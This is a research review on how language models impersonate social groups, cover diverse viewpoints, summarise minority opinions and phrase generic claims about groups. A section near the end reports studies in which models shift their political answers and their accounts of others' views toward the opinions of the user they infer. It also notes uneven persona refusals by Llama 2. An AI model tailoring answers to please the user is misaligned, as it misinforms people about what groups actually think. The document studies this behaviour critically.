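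Flattening was much more consistent. The models' answers varied less than members' answers on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When the models spoke as non-binary people, they often described having their pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used "they". One human participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

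### Names instead of labels, and higher temperature

A personal name might work better than a group label if the trouble with the label is that outsiders use it, because authors' names often appear beside their own writing. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre and told the model to speak exactly like that person. They tried two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

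When prompts used names instead of labels, the replies for Black men and women were often closer to members' answers, though they still didn't fully match. Black men on Llama 2 were among the exceptions, and names helped less for White men and women. Using names is easy, but it doesn't help the groups that most need it, because a name doesn't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary. A name wouldn't identify a Democrat either, and though it can suggest a religion, the model could infer little from it about whether the person is devout.

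To reduce flattening, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. Its replies contained as many unusual words as people's answers only at 1.4, when the model began to write nonsense, and they still varied less on the three measures of meaning or opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues' post-trained models also wrote very similar replies at a high temperature, so raising the temperature seems to be a poor way to reduce flattening in free text.

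A designer might ask a model to answer as women, Black people and pensioners only to collect a wider range of ideas about a product, which doesn't always require naming groups. On three questions of this kind, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from personas that didn't mention race, gender, age or disability. Personas with random details, such as a cat named George, usually worked best, partly because the replies repeated those details. Even astrological signs worked well on one model. Such prompts also avoid GPT-4's idea of how a Black woman talks, which included openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey".

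### When the persona crowds out the topic

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to detect caricature using only the model's own replies, which is useful because most developers can't recruit 200 people for every group they want to simulate. A caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart, so the method tests whether a persona's replies stand out and then whether they reflect the persona at the expense of the topic.

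For the first check, the model writes 100 comments on a topic as, say, a non-binary person, and 100 as "a person". A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, is trained on most of the comments and then predicts which persona the model was using in the rest. If it is right only half the time, the persona makes no detectable difference, so the comments can't be caricatures.

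A persona can stand out for good reasons, though. Conservatives and liberals should give different answers about gun control. The second check therefore compares the comments with two reference points: what "a person" writes about the topic, and what the persona writes when the prompt gives no topic. Cheng and colleagues identify the words that distinguish the two and use their embeddings to draw a line from one to the other. If R is the average position of the comments along this line, D the position of the default person's comments and P the position of the persona without a topic, then

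caricature score = (R − D) / (P − D)

A score of 0 means the comments are as focused on the topic as the default person's. At 1, they read as though the model had been given no topic and was only describing the persona. If D is 0.1, P is 0.6 and R is 0.3, the score is 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default more accurately than chance, and it was right more than 95 percent of the time in an interview format. In a format that imitated an online forum, the caricature score was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it wrote about identity and activism, while the default person wrote about computers.

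General and uncontroversial topics, such as health or relationships, produced the most caricature, apparently because they gave the model little to use besides the persona. When the researchers made health questions more specific in five steps, the caricature scores fell at each step. Asking a specific question is an easy precaution, and it also works for groups whose members nobody has surveyed.

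A portrayal can score low and still be inaccurate. GPT-4's comments as a woman scored low but contained various gender stereotypes. One comment, written when the prompt gave no topic, praised a new vacuum cleaner. A high score can also be legitimate, since a Catholic asked about philosophy and religion may write a reply full of Catholic ideas. The method has no human answers for comparison, so it can identify replies that need checking but can't be used to determine whether members would have written them.

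### Which groups sound most alike

Flattening affects nearly every group, but perhaps not equally. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts included stories, biographies and social media profiles. They then measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

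Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Two of the stories about African American men were almost identical, and both began "In a world divided by prejudice". Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and for White Americans the difference between the sexes was not significant.

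Lee and colleagues compared the groups only with each other, so their results don't show how varied the texts should have been. Some of the similarity could come from the model naming a person's race more often when the person isn't White. The results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, who found relatively little caricature of Asian people in GPT-4. But the two studies measure different things, since stories can be much alike without being about race.

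People have a similar bias. Studies have found that even members of lower-status groups tend to see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one, although psychologists first thought that everyone sees other groups as more uniform than their own. So even a model trained only on what members write about their own groups might describe members of minorities as more alike than members of the dominant group.

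### When the parts don't add up to the group

In a real survey, the answers of Black women and of all other women together make up the answers of women. A model answers each persona prompt separately, so its answers for the two smaller groups need not add up to its answers for women. Li and colleagues tested this with two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on immigrants without legal status. They combined sex, race, education and religion into 395 personas that matched real respondents, and recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models gave to each answer.

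On abortion, half of the real respondents said a woman should always be able to choose, and 23 percent would allow it only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly gave the first answer when the personas included sex, race and education. When the researchers added religion and combined the results, the second answer became the most common. The added detail had changed the personas' majority opinion, even though they still represented the same population. The effect was smaller on immigration, probably because the models gave nearly every persona the same answer.

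Li and colleagues also counted the subgroups in which over 95 percent gave the same answer.

| Subgroups that almost entirely agree | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 40% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 30% | fewer |

The human figures are almost certainly too high. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with only one respondent is always unanimous. Small subgroups don't inflate the models' figures in this way, so the models probably flatten these groups more than the table suggests, and the two smaller Llama models may do so too.

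The study's title refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases such as "they say". Li and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt retrieves what people commonly say about a group rather than sampling an individual from it. That would explain the inconsistency, because what people say about women in general isn't the sum of what they say about Catholic women, Black women and so on. This is an interpretation, and the experiment didn't compare the models' answers with outsiders' beliefs.

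One proposed remedy is to ask about many subgroups and combine the answers in proportion to each subgroup's size. This can produce more varied answers, but on abortion the most detailed version also got the majority view wrong. A user who tries it should at least compare the combined answer with the model's direct answer for the whole group, because if the two conflict, at least one is wrong.

### Newer evidence on personas and stereotypes

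Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit published in March 2026, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues used the somewhat newer GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. They asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their values and similar subjects, which produced 756 texts. The three models then answered the same questions while posing as people with matching traits. Each model did this with four versions of the prompt, producing 1,512 personas in total.

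The real people wrote mostly about work, family, time and other people, whatever their race. The generated personas used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic people, "abuela" (grandmother). "Atlanta" was among the most distinctive words for Black personas. White personas had fewer words that marked them as a group. The generated texts also covered a narrower range of content, with a diversity score of 1.71 compared with 1.91 for the human texts.

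The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each prompt stated the persona's race, giving them a cue to mention it that the participants didn't have. But race remained prominent when the prompt also gave an occupation, relationship status and other details, so the models weren't mentioning race only because they had no other facts to use.

The generated personas were also too cheerful. On an automatic measure of positive tone, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found a similar pattern in personas for product design. Readers could tell ten AI-generated personas from ten written by design researchers, and found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative but also more positive and stereotypical. Checking only for hostile language can therefore miss stereotypes in flattering descriptions.

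When models give ratings instead of writing descriptions, the bias can go the other way. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared ratings of 50 groups by 193 people and five open models. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual men more positively. The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between people's ratings of different traits. All five models were also markedly less faithful for some groups than for others when the researchers compared groups by race, disability, nationality, language or social class.

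This study measures how people in general see a group, not how its members speak. If models simply repeated outsiders' opinions, they should do well on it. They don't, which suggests that "the outsider's view" is too simple a description of what they have learned. But human raters may hide their prejudices, in which case the models could be closer to people's real opinions than the distances suggest.

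Current models still share some human patterns of stereotyping, such as the tendency to see a group as warm but not very competent, or the reverse. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate 34 regional groups on both qualities. In all six, groups rated warmer tended to be rated less competent. The correlation was −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only −0.16 for GPT-5.4, which was not statistically significant. The newest models evidently differ in how strongly they show this pattern, and nobody appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' comparison of members and outsiders with them.

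### The objection to speaking for others

Some philosophers would object to using a model in place of blind people even if it spoke exactly as they do. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether speaking for others is "ever a valid practice", especially when they are less privileged than the speaker. The article opens with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because these books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

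Their complaint, as Alcoff reports it, was about who gets published and heard, not about whether the stories were accurate. The same complaint applies to a company that interviews simulated blind people instead of real ones, however good the simulation is. Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when others speak for a group. Parents and carers of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for inclusion and less stigma has received less attention.

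One can reply that silence also does harm, because if only members may speak for a group, those with no access to a conversation are left out of it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that some researchers want to use models to study small minorities and other hard-to-reach people. A refusal to speak can also treat groups unequally. Llama 2 13B refused to play Jews far more often than Catholics. It avoided offensive portrayals of Jews by leaving them out.

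According to the encyclopedia article *Linda Martín Alcoff*, Alcoff proposes four sets of questions for people who speak for others, rather than asking everyone to stay silent. They should ask, for example, whether they want to speak in order to dominate, and how their social position affects what they say. A model has no social position in the ordinary sense, but its developers and the people who wrote its training text do. Spivak's *Can the Subaltern Speak?* criticises Western intellectuals who wrote as though they had no position of their own, and a chatbot's neutral tone can give the same false impression.

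The argument that groups would otherwise go unheard is a better defence of describing a group than of impersonating it. A chatbot can tell a user what named organisations of blind people have published about a law without pretending to be blind, so declining to impersonate blind people doesn't leave them unheard. Impersonation is easier to defend in a pilot for a study with real participants, or when the material would distress them, and Wang and colleagues accept both as possible uses. But a model has little of people's writing to learn from if they seldom write online, which makes impersonation harder to defend for the people researchers most want to reach. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet.

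Even a member of a group may not represent it faithfully. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) discusses an essay by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who is uneasy about being asked in elite settings to speak for poor Black people. Táíwò is Black but belongs to an elite, and may have little in common with poor Black people.

The same difficulty affects a remedy suggested by Shomir Wilson, one of the researchers on the persona audit. He told Penn State that the communities a persona is meant to represent should help check it. Members could catch mistakes that survey and caricature scores would miss, but someone has to choose the members. Of the 100 non-binary people in Wang and colleagues' study, 80 were White and 81 were under 35. A panel like that might approve a portrayal that older or Black non-binary people would not recognise themselves in.

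## Do balanced answers and summaries represent the people they name?

When asked whether the government should restrict guns, a chatbot will usually set out several positions and often name a group that holds each one. Developers and researchers have focused mostly on whether the answer includes all the positions, and much less on whether it attributes each one to the right group.

### What developers ask for

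OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a public rulebook called the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for how models should behave. The rules of an earlier version included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI also told models not to steer users by stressing some key perspectives and omitting others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. For example, a question about climate policy should get both economic and environmental arguments.

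These rules cover which views appear. A model could follow all of them and still credit the environmental argument to the wrong party. The same list includes "Do not lie", but a model that is mistaken about a group isn't lying. OpenAI revises the document, so the current wording may differ.

Rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic uses a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, to train its model Claude, but acknowledges in the preface that Claude might not always live up to it. Finding out whether people feel represented by an answer requires asking them.

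### Covering the range of reasonable views

The Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term Overton pluralism for answers that include every reasonable view on a question. A view counts as reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

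*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. It has 60 questions, 15 on American politics and 45 on wider subjects such as religion, work and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of the questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

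People who vote alike probably share a viewpoint, so the researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is then

coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints

and a model's overall score is its average over all questions. A second version of the score gives each viewpoint a weight equal to its share of the participants. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that covers only these two viewpoints scores 2/6, or 0.33, in the first version and 0.66 in the second.

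The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 in the first version. The table compares their average with some reference points.

| | All viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints count by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| An answer that covers one viewpoint | 0.17 | |
| An answer that covers only the most popular viewpoint | | 0.52 |

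An answer that satisfied only the largest group would therefore get a better weighted score than all of the eight models except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may share a viewpoint and still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

Each question had only about 60 participants, so a viewpoint with 5 percent support had about three people behind it. Those three people's ratings determine whether an answer covers the viewpoint. In the first version, that viewpoint counts as much as the one held by the 61 percent. The rankings also depend on the subject. On the 15 political questions, scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, and DeepSeek V3 came last.

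Because such studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first in the predicted ranking but seventh in the human one. Predicting whether people feel represented is also a way of attributing views to them, and Gemini's predictions aren't accurate enough to replace people's own ratings.

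A model may also leave views out because it won't argue for them. *POW* (2025), an audit of which political positions models will defend, found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal (libertarian) ones. Most would argue for positions further to the liberal left than their own. Each new version of Meta's Llama models covered more of the political range, up to half of it. These results are a reason to check how well models describe libertarians, but they don't prove that models do it badly, because describing libertarians' reasons is easier than arguing their case.

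### Does a balanced answer look balanced?

Readers often judge an answer by whether it seems to favour one party, which has little to do with how many views it covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their political scores with an earlier study in which Americans read pairs of answers and judged their slant. Those readers saw all seven models that were in both studies as leaning towards the Democrats. They tended to see the models with better coverage as more slanted. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

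A vague answer that offends nobody may look neutral while leaving out most of what people think. Telling a model to be neutral makes its answers seem less slanted, apparently because it then uses more ambivalent words, but these words don't add any viewpoints.

### Coverage of an online discussion

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its range of views from Reddit rather than from recruited participants. Its method, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 discussions from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. It splits the comments into single claims and groups the claims that express the same opinion. A language model then checks which of these opinions appear in a chatbot's answer.

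When the prompt revealed the user's opinion, the answers covered fewer views and tended to omit opposing ones. A user who starts with "I think rent control is a mistake" may get a narrower account of the debate than one who just asks about rent control. Users may easily avoid this by leaving their own opinion out of the question.

PluralEval probably overstates coverage. In a check of 100 pairs of answers and opinions, the language model's judgments matched those of human raters 80 percent of the time, and most of its errors were false matches, such as accepting a different opinion on the same subject. Mundada and colleagues argue that this bias affects all models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. That is plausible but would need checking for each model. One of the paper's reviewers also objected that nobody had shown that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic.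 Reddit users are also not a representative sample of any country.

### Why coverage is not attribution

Suppose a chatbot writes that Democrats oppose the death penalty because courts make mistakes, Republicans see it as a just punishment, and Catholics reject it on religious grounds. The answer covers the main views, but about half of Democrats and most American Catholics favour the death penalty, so it misrepresents many people in two of the three groups.

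A coverage test can completely miss views credited to the wrong group. If the chatbot swapped the groups' names, the answer would still contain the same views, which is all PluralEval checks. In OvertonBench, participants rate how well an answer represents their perspective. A Democrat who favours the death penalty might give an answer a 5 because it includes their reasons, even though it credits them to Republicans. Another might give it a 1 because of that attribution. The rating doesn't separate whether the answer includes a person's views from whether it credits them to the right group.

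Coverage also doesn't depend on how much space each view gets. An answer that gives each of the six viewpoints on gun control one paragraph scores 1.0 in both versions, because the weights only affect the penalty for leaving a view out. Readers of that answer couldn't tell that one viewpoint has about twelve times as many supporters as another. Giving each view space in proportion to its support would leave a 5 percent view with half a sentence, too little to explain it. It seems better to explain each view and state roughly how many people hold it.

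To test attribution, researchers would have to list each view that an answer attributes to a group, then look up what share of the group holds it. The surveys behind OpinionQA could supply many of these shares for American groups. Wu and Bodhwani's review includes no group-level coverage studies, so this kind of test would be new, but it would not be difficult.

Developers can train models to list more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small models by rewarding answers that matched more of the views on a reference list and didn't repeat themselves. Before the training, one model with 3 billion parameters had an average coverage score of 27 out of 100 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After the training, it averaged 47 even when the prompt didn't ask for them.

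The reward also includes a small amount for lines that begin "In the perspective of" and a name, but no part of it depends on whether anyone matching that name holds the view. The reference list comes from a collection of views that a model wrote and people reviewed. Where a situation had fewer than five views, Fu and colleagues used a language model to add more. A model trained this way may well learn to produce five perspectives on a question on which nearly everyone agrees.

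### Would members recognise the description?

An answer can attribute the right position to a group and still give reasons that the group's members would never give. A natural check is to show the answer to those members. The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" is a strict version of this check. People who can pose as their opponents without the opponents noticing probably understand them.

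Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a 2019 test of whether partisans could pass as members of the other party. The researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. About half told the truth, and the rest posed as members of the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes.

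The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. They found the fake statements as partisan as the real ones, so the imitators hadn't posed as moderates. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as weak partisans did.

This result can be consistent with the evidence that partisans misjudge each other. To pose as a Republican, a writer needs only one argument that some Republicans make. Estimating how many Republicans accept that argument is a separate skill, which the writer could easily lack. The researchers also suspect that some wrong estimates in earlier studies were just a way for people to express dislike.

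Passing this test would prove rather little about a model. Ordinary opponents can pass it in a hundred words, and a stereotype could pass as long as some real members fit it. Readers also judge one statement at a time, so they can't notice when a model flattens the range of views within a group. A model could write a hundred near-identical paragraphs as a Democrat who opposes the death penalty and convince the reader every time, without ever representing the half of Democrats who favour it.

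A failure would be more informative, because it would mean that members can detect something false in the model's version of them. But readers may not be the best detectors. A statistical model sorted the real and fake statements correctly about 70 percent of the time, so the imitators had left traces that people missed. GPT-4 was used only to judge 48 statements, and it rated them as real even more often than the human readers did.

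A better test of a model would have members compare a set of statements by real members with a set by the model. Experimental History also suggests using longer texts or letting readers question the writers, either of which might expose imitators that readers miss in a short paragraph.

### What happens to minority views in summaries

When a model summarises a public consultation, the participants have already written down their views, so there is no need to guess them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well such summaries represent participants. The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a model's summary, including how well it represented that opinion.

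The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores how well a summary represents a given opinion, from 0 to 1. They used it to compare 18 models and found modest differences. Average scores, which also include how informative, neutral and useful for policy the summaries were, ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Summaries improved only until the number of opinions reached about 100, so a city that receives 2,000 comments may not get a better summary than one that receives 100.

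To see what happens to minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority views in two ways. Some participants said their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and a program separately picked out the opinions with the most unusual content, such as one that tariffs help restart conversations about race.

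| How much lower minority opinions scored | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered their opinion unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Opinions picked at random differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. But the gaps are not large. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 is less than 0.2 of a point.

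The trained model might account for some of the difference. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is moderate, though much better than the general-purpose models tested alongside it. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote vaguely, saying, for instance, that more data was needed, and a vague opinion is hard to match with any summary. The two kinds of minority also hardly overlapped. Many people who felt unusual had written something quite ordinary, and the people with the most unusual arguments mostly didn't think of themselves as a minority.

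A lower score for a rare view isn't necessarily a fault either. A one-page summary of a thousand opinions can't include every one, and giving the point about tariffs and race as much room as the point about prices would misrepresent the debate. The study didn't measure whether the summaries stated how common each view was, which matters more for fairness to both sides. Its minorities also weren't social groups, so it can't show whether a summary would attribute shop owners' opinions to "residents".

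*PERSPECTRA* (2026) gives some reason to expect mistakes of that kind. It tested models on arguments about 100 controversial topics and found that the models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints and misread concessions. Someone who writes "some murderers deserve to die, of course, but courts make mistakes" is conceding a point to the other side, but a model could easily count the comment as support for the death penalty.

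A sensible safeguard for a consultation is to first sort the comments by position and type of commenter, have a person check a sample, and include the counts in the summary. The model then only has to explain each position, and readers can see that a claim about shop owners comes from, say, 14 of them.

### When the model thinks it knows who is asking

Models adjust their own opinions to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) collected 30,990 answers to political questions from six models, varying how the user was described. For the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, it compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

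| How the user was described | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The opening phrase "As a conservative Republican" moved every model to the Republican side on most questions. By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, this shift was eight times as large as the one for a progressive Democrat. The models may have had less room to move left, but they also seemed to treat the user as left-leaning from the start. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time if the user was not described, 87 percent if the user was described as a progressive, and 19 percent if described as a conservative. When asked who the user probably was, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic.

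The researchers asked models for their own views, so their results don't show whether models' accounts of groups also change depending on who asks. A model has no fixed opinion on abortion to check its answers against, but the share of Democrats who favour the death penalty is the same whoever asks. If a model tells a Republican that 35 percent of Democrats favour it and tells a Democrat that 50 percent do, it is misinforming at least one of them.

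The best evidence comes from Mundada and colleagues, who had models judge which of two opinions had received more votes in a Reddit discussion. On the forum about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the user, and 71.2 percent when the prompt stated one of the user's beliefs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The user's opinion therefore modestly distorted the model's account of what other people think. These figures cover one model and one website, and the members of a forum are a looser group than a party or a church.

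A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of Democrats, Catholics or Egyptians hold a view, change only the description of the user, and compare the answers with a survey. Anyone who relies on a chatbot for such a figure can do a rough version by asking once as a supporter and once as an opponent, in separate conversations. The further apart the two answers are, the less reason there is to trust the figure.

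## Do statements such as "members of this group believe" mislead readers about how far the group agrees?

When a chatbot writes "Democrats oppose the death penalty", it gives no number, so readers have to guess how many Democrats hold this view. Psychological research on generic statements like this one suggests they will guess too high. But the key experiments used invented animals and peoples, and readers may treat the opinions of real groups differently.

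### How people understand generic statements

Whether a generic statement sounds true depends only partly on how many members it fits. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, though only female ducks lay eggs. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* gives the example of "Germans are right-handed", which seems false although most Germans are. People also accept generics about rare but alarming traits. In an experiment summarised in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, people accepted statements like "sharks attack people" 77 percent of the time, not far below the 96 percent for statements like "tigers have stripes". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposed in 2008 that people readily accept generics about dangerous traits, which would make sense if overlooking a danger does serious harm.

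Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested how much evidence people need before they accept a generic statement and how much they infer from one. They used invented animals so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others were told the percentage, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, and said whether the sentence was true. The estimates averaged about 95 percent, while the percentages at which people accepted the sentence averaged about 70 percent.

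The 70 percent is an average of all the levels at which each participant called the sentence true, not the smallest majority people required. Someone who accepted the sentence at 50, 70 and 90 percent and rejected it at 10 and 30 would score exactly 70, so we would expect this average from people who accept a generic when only half of the animals fit it. When the sentence began with "most", the two averages were equivalent, so the gap comes from the generic wording and not from the scoring.

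### From invented animals to real opinions

Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the experiment with groups of people. Across four studies, 665 Americans read sentences such as "Xs sleep under trees" about the inhabitants of a remote island. Participants took these sentences to describe a much larger share of the group than they needed before accepting the sentences as true. The gap was about as large for people as for animals, even though participants who had not read a generic sentence expected groups of people to be more varied than animals.

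These were still traits and habits of invented peoples. Nobody has met an X, whereas most American readers know some Democrats and know that they disagree with each other. A theory by Tessler and Goodman, which Cella and colleagues discuss, can be used to estimate how much this knowledge matters. According to the theory, a generic tells readers that the share of members is above some threshold, but not what the threshold is. If readers consider every threshold equally likely, then

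P(share | generic) ∝ P(share) × share

where P(share) is how likely the reader thought that share was beforehand. The table applies this to three imaginary readers, each of whom considers the listed shares equally likely.

| Shares the reader thought possible | Best guess before the generic | Best guess after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 50% | 91% |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% | 50% | 66% |
| 45%, 50% or 55% | 50% | 50% |

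A reader who expects members of a group to share the same beliefs will take "members of this group believe" to mean that nearly all of them do. People make a similar inference when told that lorches, an imaginary kind of animal, have purple feathers, because animals of one kind usually all have purple feathers or all lack them. The generic has almost no effect on a reader who already knows that the group is closely divided. If the theory is right, generics mislead people most about groups they know little about, so a statement about what Jains believe would mislead most American readers more than one about Democrats.

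The evidence for the theory is mixed. In one study, Cella and colleagues found that participants gave lower estimates for dangerous traits, such as carrying a deadly virus, which fits the theory because people expect such traits to be rare. The theory also suggests that participants who expected people to vary more than animals should have given lower estimates for people, but they didn't.

Van Rooij and Schulz's competing theory is that readers confuse how typical a trait is of a group with how common it is. This resembles the explanation that party stereotypes arise because people give too much weight to whatever distinguishes one party from the other. If the theory is correct, chatbots could make the problem worse by listing groups side by side, as they often do. "Democrats oppose the death penalty, while Republicans support it" draws attention to the contrast, and a reader could easily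 forget that about half of Democrats also support it. However, the theory also predicts higher estimates for dangerous traits, the opposite of what Cella and colleagues found.

### A group split 55 to 45

Suppose an invented church, the Orrenites, has 100,000 adult members. In a 2026 survey, 55 percent of them say divorced members should be able to remarry in church, and 45 percent say they should not. The church's official teaching forbids such remarriages. A chatbot could describe this in at least four ways.

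| Wording | What it claims | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Orrenites believe that divorced members should be able to remarry in church." | No particular share | Nearly all Orrenites agree, or the church teaches it |
| "Many Orrenites believe that they should." | A considerable number, perhaps 20,000 or 90,000 | A large minority, since a writer who knew of a majority would probably say so |
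| "A narrow majority of Orrenites, 55% in a 2026 survey, believe that they should." | A share, with its source and date | Orrenites are almost evenly divided |
| "The official teaching is that they may not." | The church's position, and nothing about its members | Most Orrenites agree with the teaching |

If readers take the first sentence to mean 95 percent, they will imagine that 5,000 Orrenites disagree instead of 45,000. The opposite sentence, "Orrenites believe that divorced members should not remarry in church", matches the official teaching and the views of 45 percent of members. People seem willing to accept a generic when it holds for around 50 percent of a group, so some would probably accept either sentence, and both would make the church look nearly unanimous.

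"Many" avoids this, but it is equally true of the 45 percent and the 55 percent, so readers can't tell which side is larger. "Most" makes that clear, but it could still suggest too much agreement here. In Cimpian and colleagues' experiment, people took "most" to mean about the same share that they required before accepting it. Someone who accepts "most" at 70 and 90 percent but not at 50 accepts it at an average of 80 percent, so readers of "most Orrenites" might well picture a majority of about that size.

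The percentage is the most informative option, but only if the survey is good enough to support it. With fewer than about 380 respondents in a simple random sample, the margin of error on 55 percent is more than five points, so the survey can't establish that a majority is in favour. A chatbot should also say how many respondents were undecided, because the other 45 percent may not all be against.

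When a survey finds that church members' views differ from official teaching, as with Catholics and contraception, the model's answer should state the teaching separately. Otherwise, readers could assume that the church has changed it.

### Do models leave out the numbers?

A model that has read a survey report could simply repeat its percentages. There is good evidence that models often drop such details, though it comes from summaries of scientific research and doesn't concern named groups. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a broader claim than its source:

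- It replaces a claim about a stated quantity with a generic.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment was effective" becomes "the treatment is effective".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to make broad claims of these kinds. Across the models, the most common change was to replace a stated quantity with a generic. A model would make this change, and also change the past tense to the present, if it turned "55 percent of Orrenites said in 2026 that divorced members should be able to remarry" into "Orrenites believe that divorced members should be able to remarry."

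Asking for accurate summaries mostly made the problem worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim, and the table shows how many of the summaries contained one.

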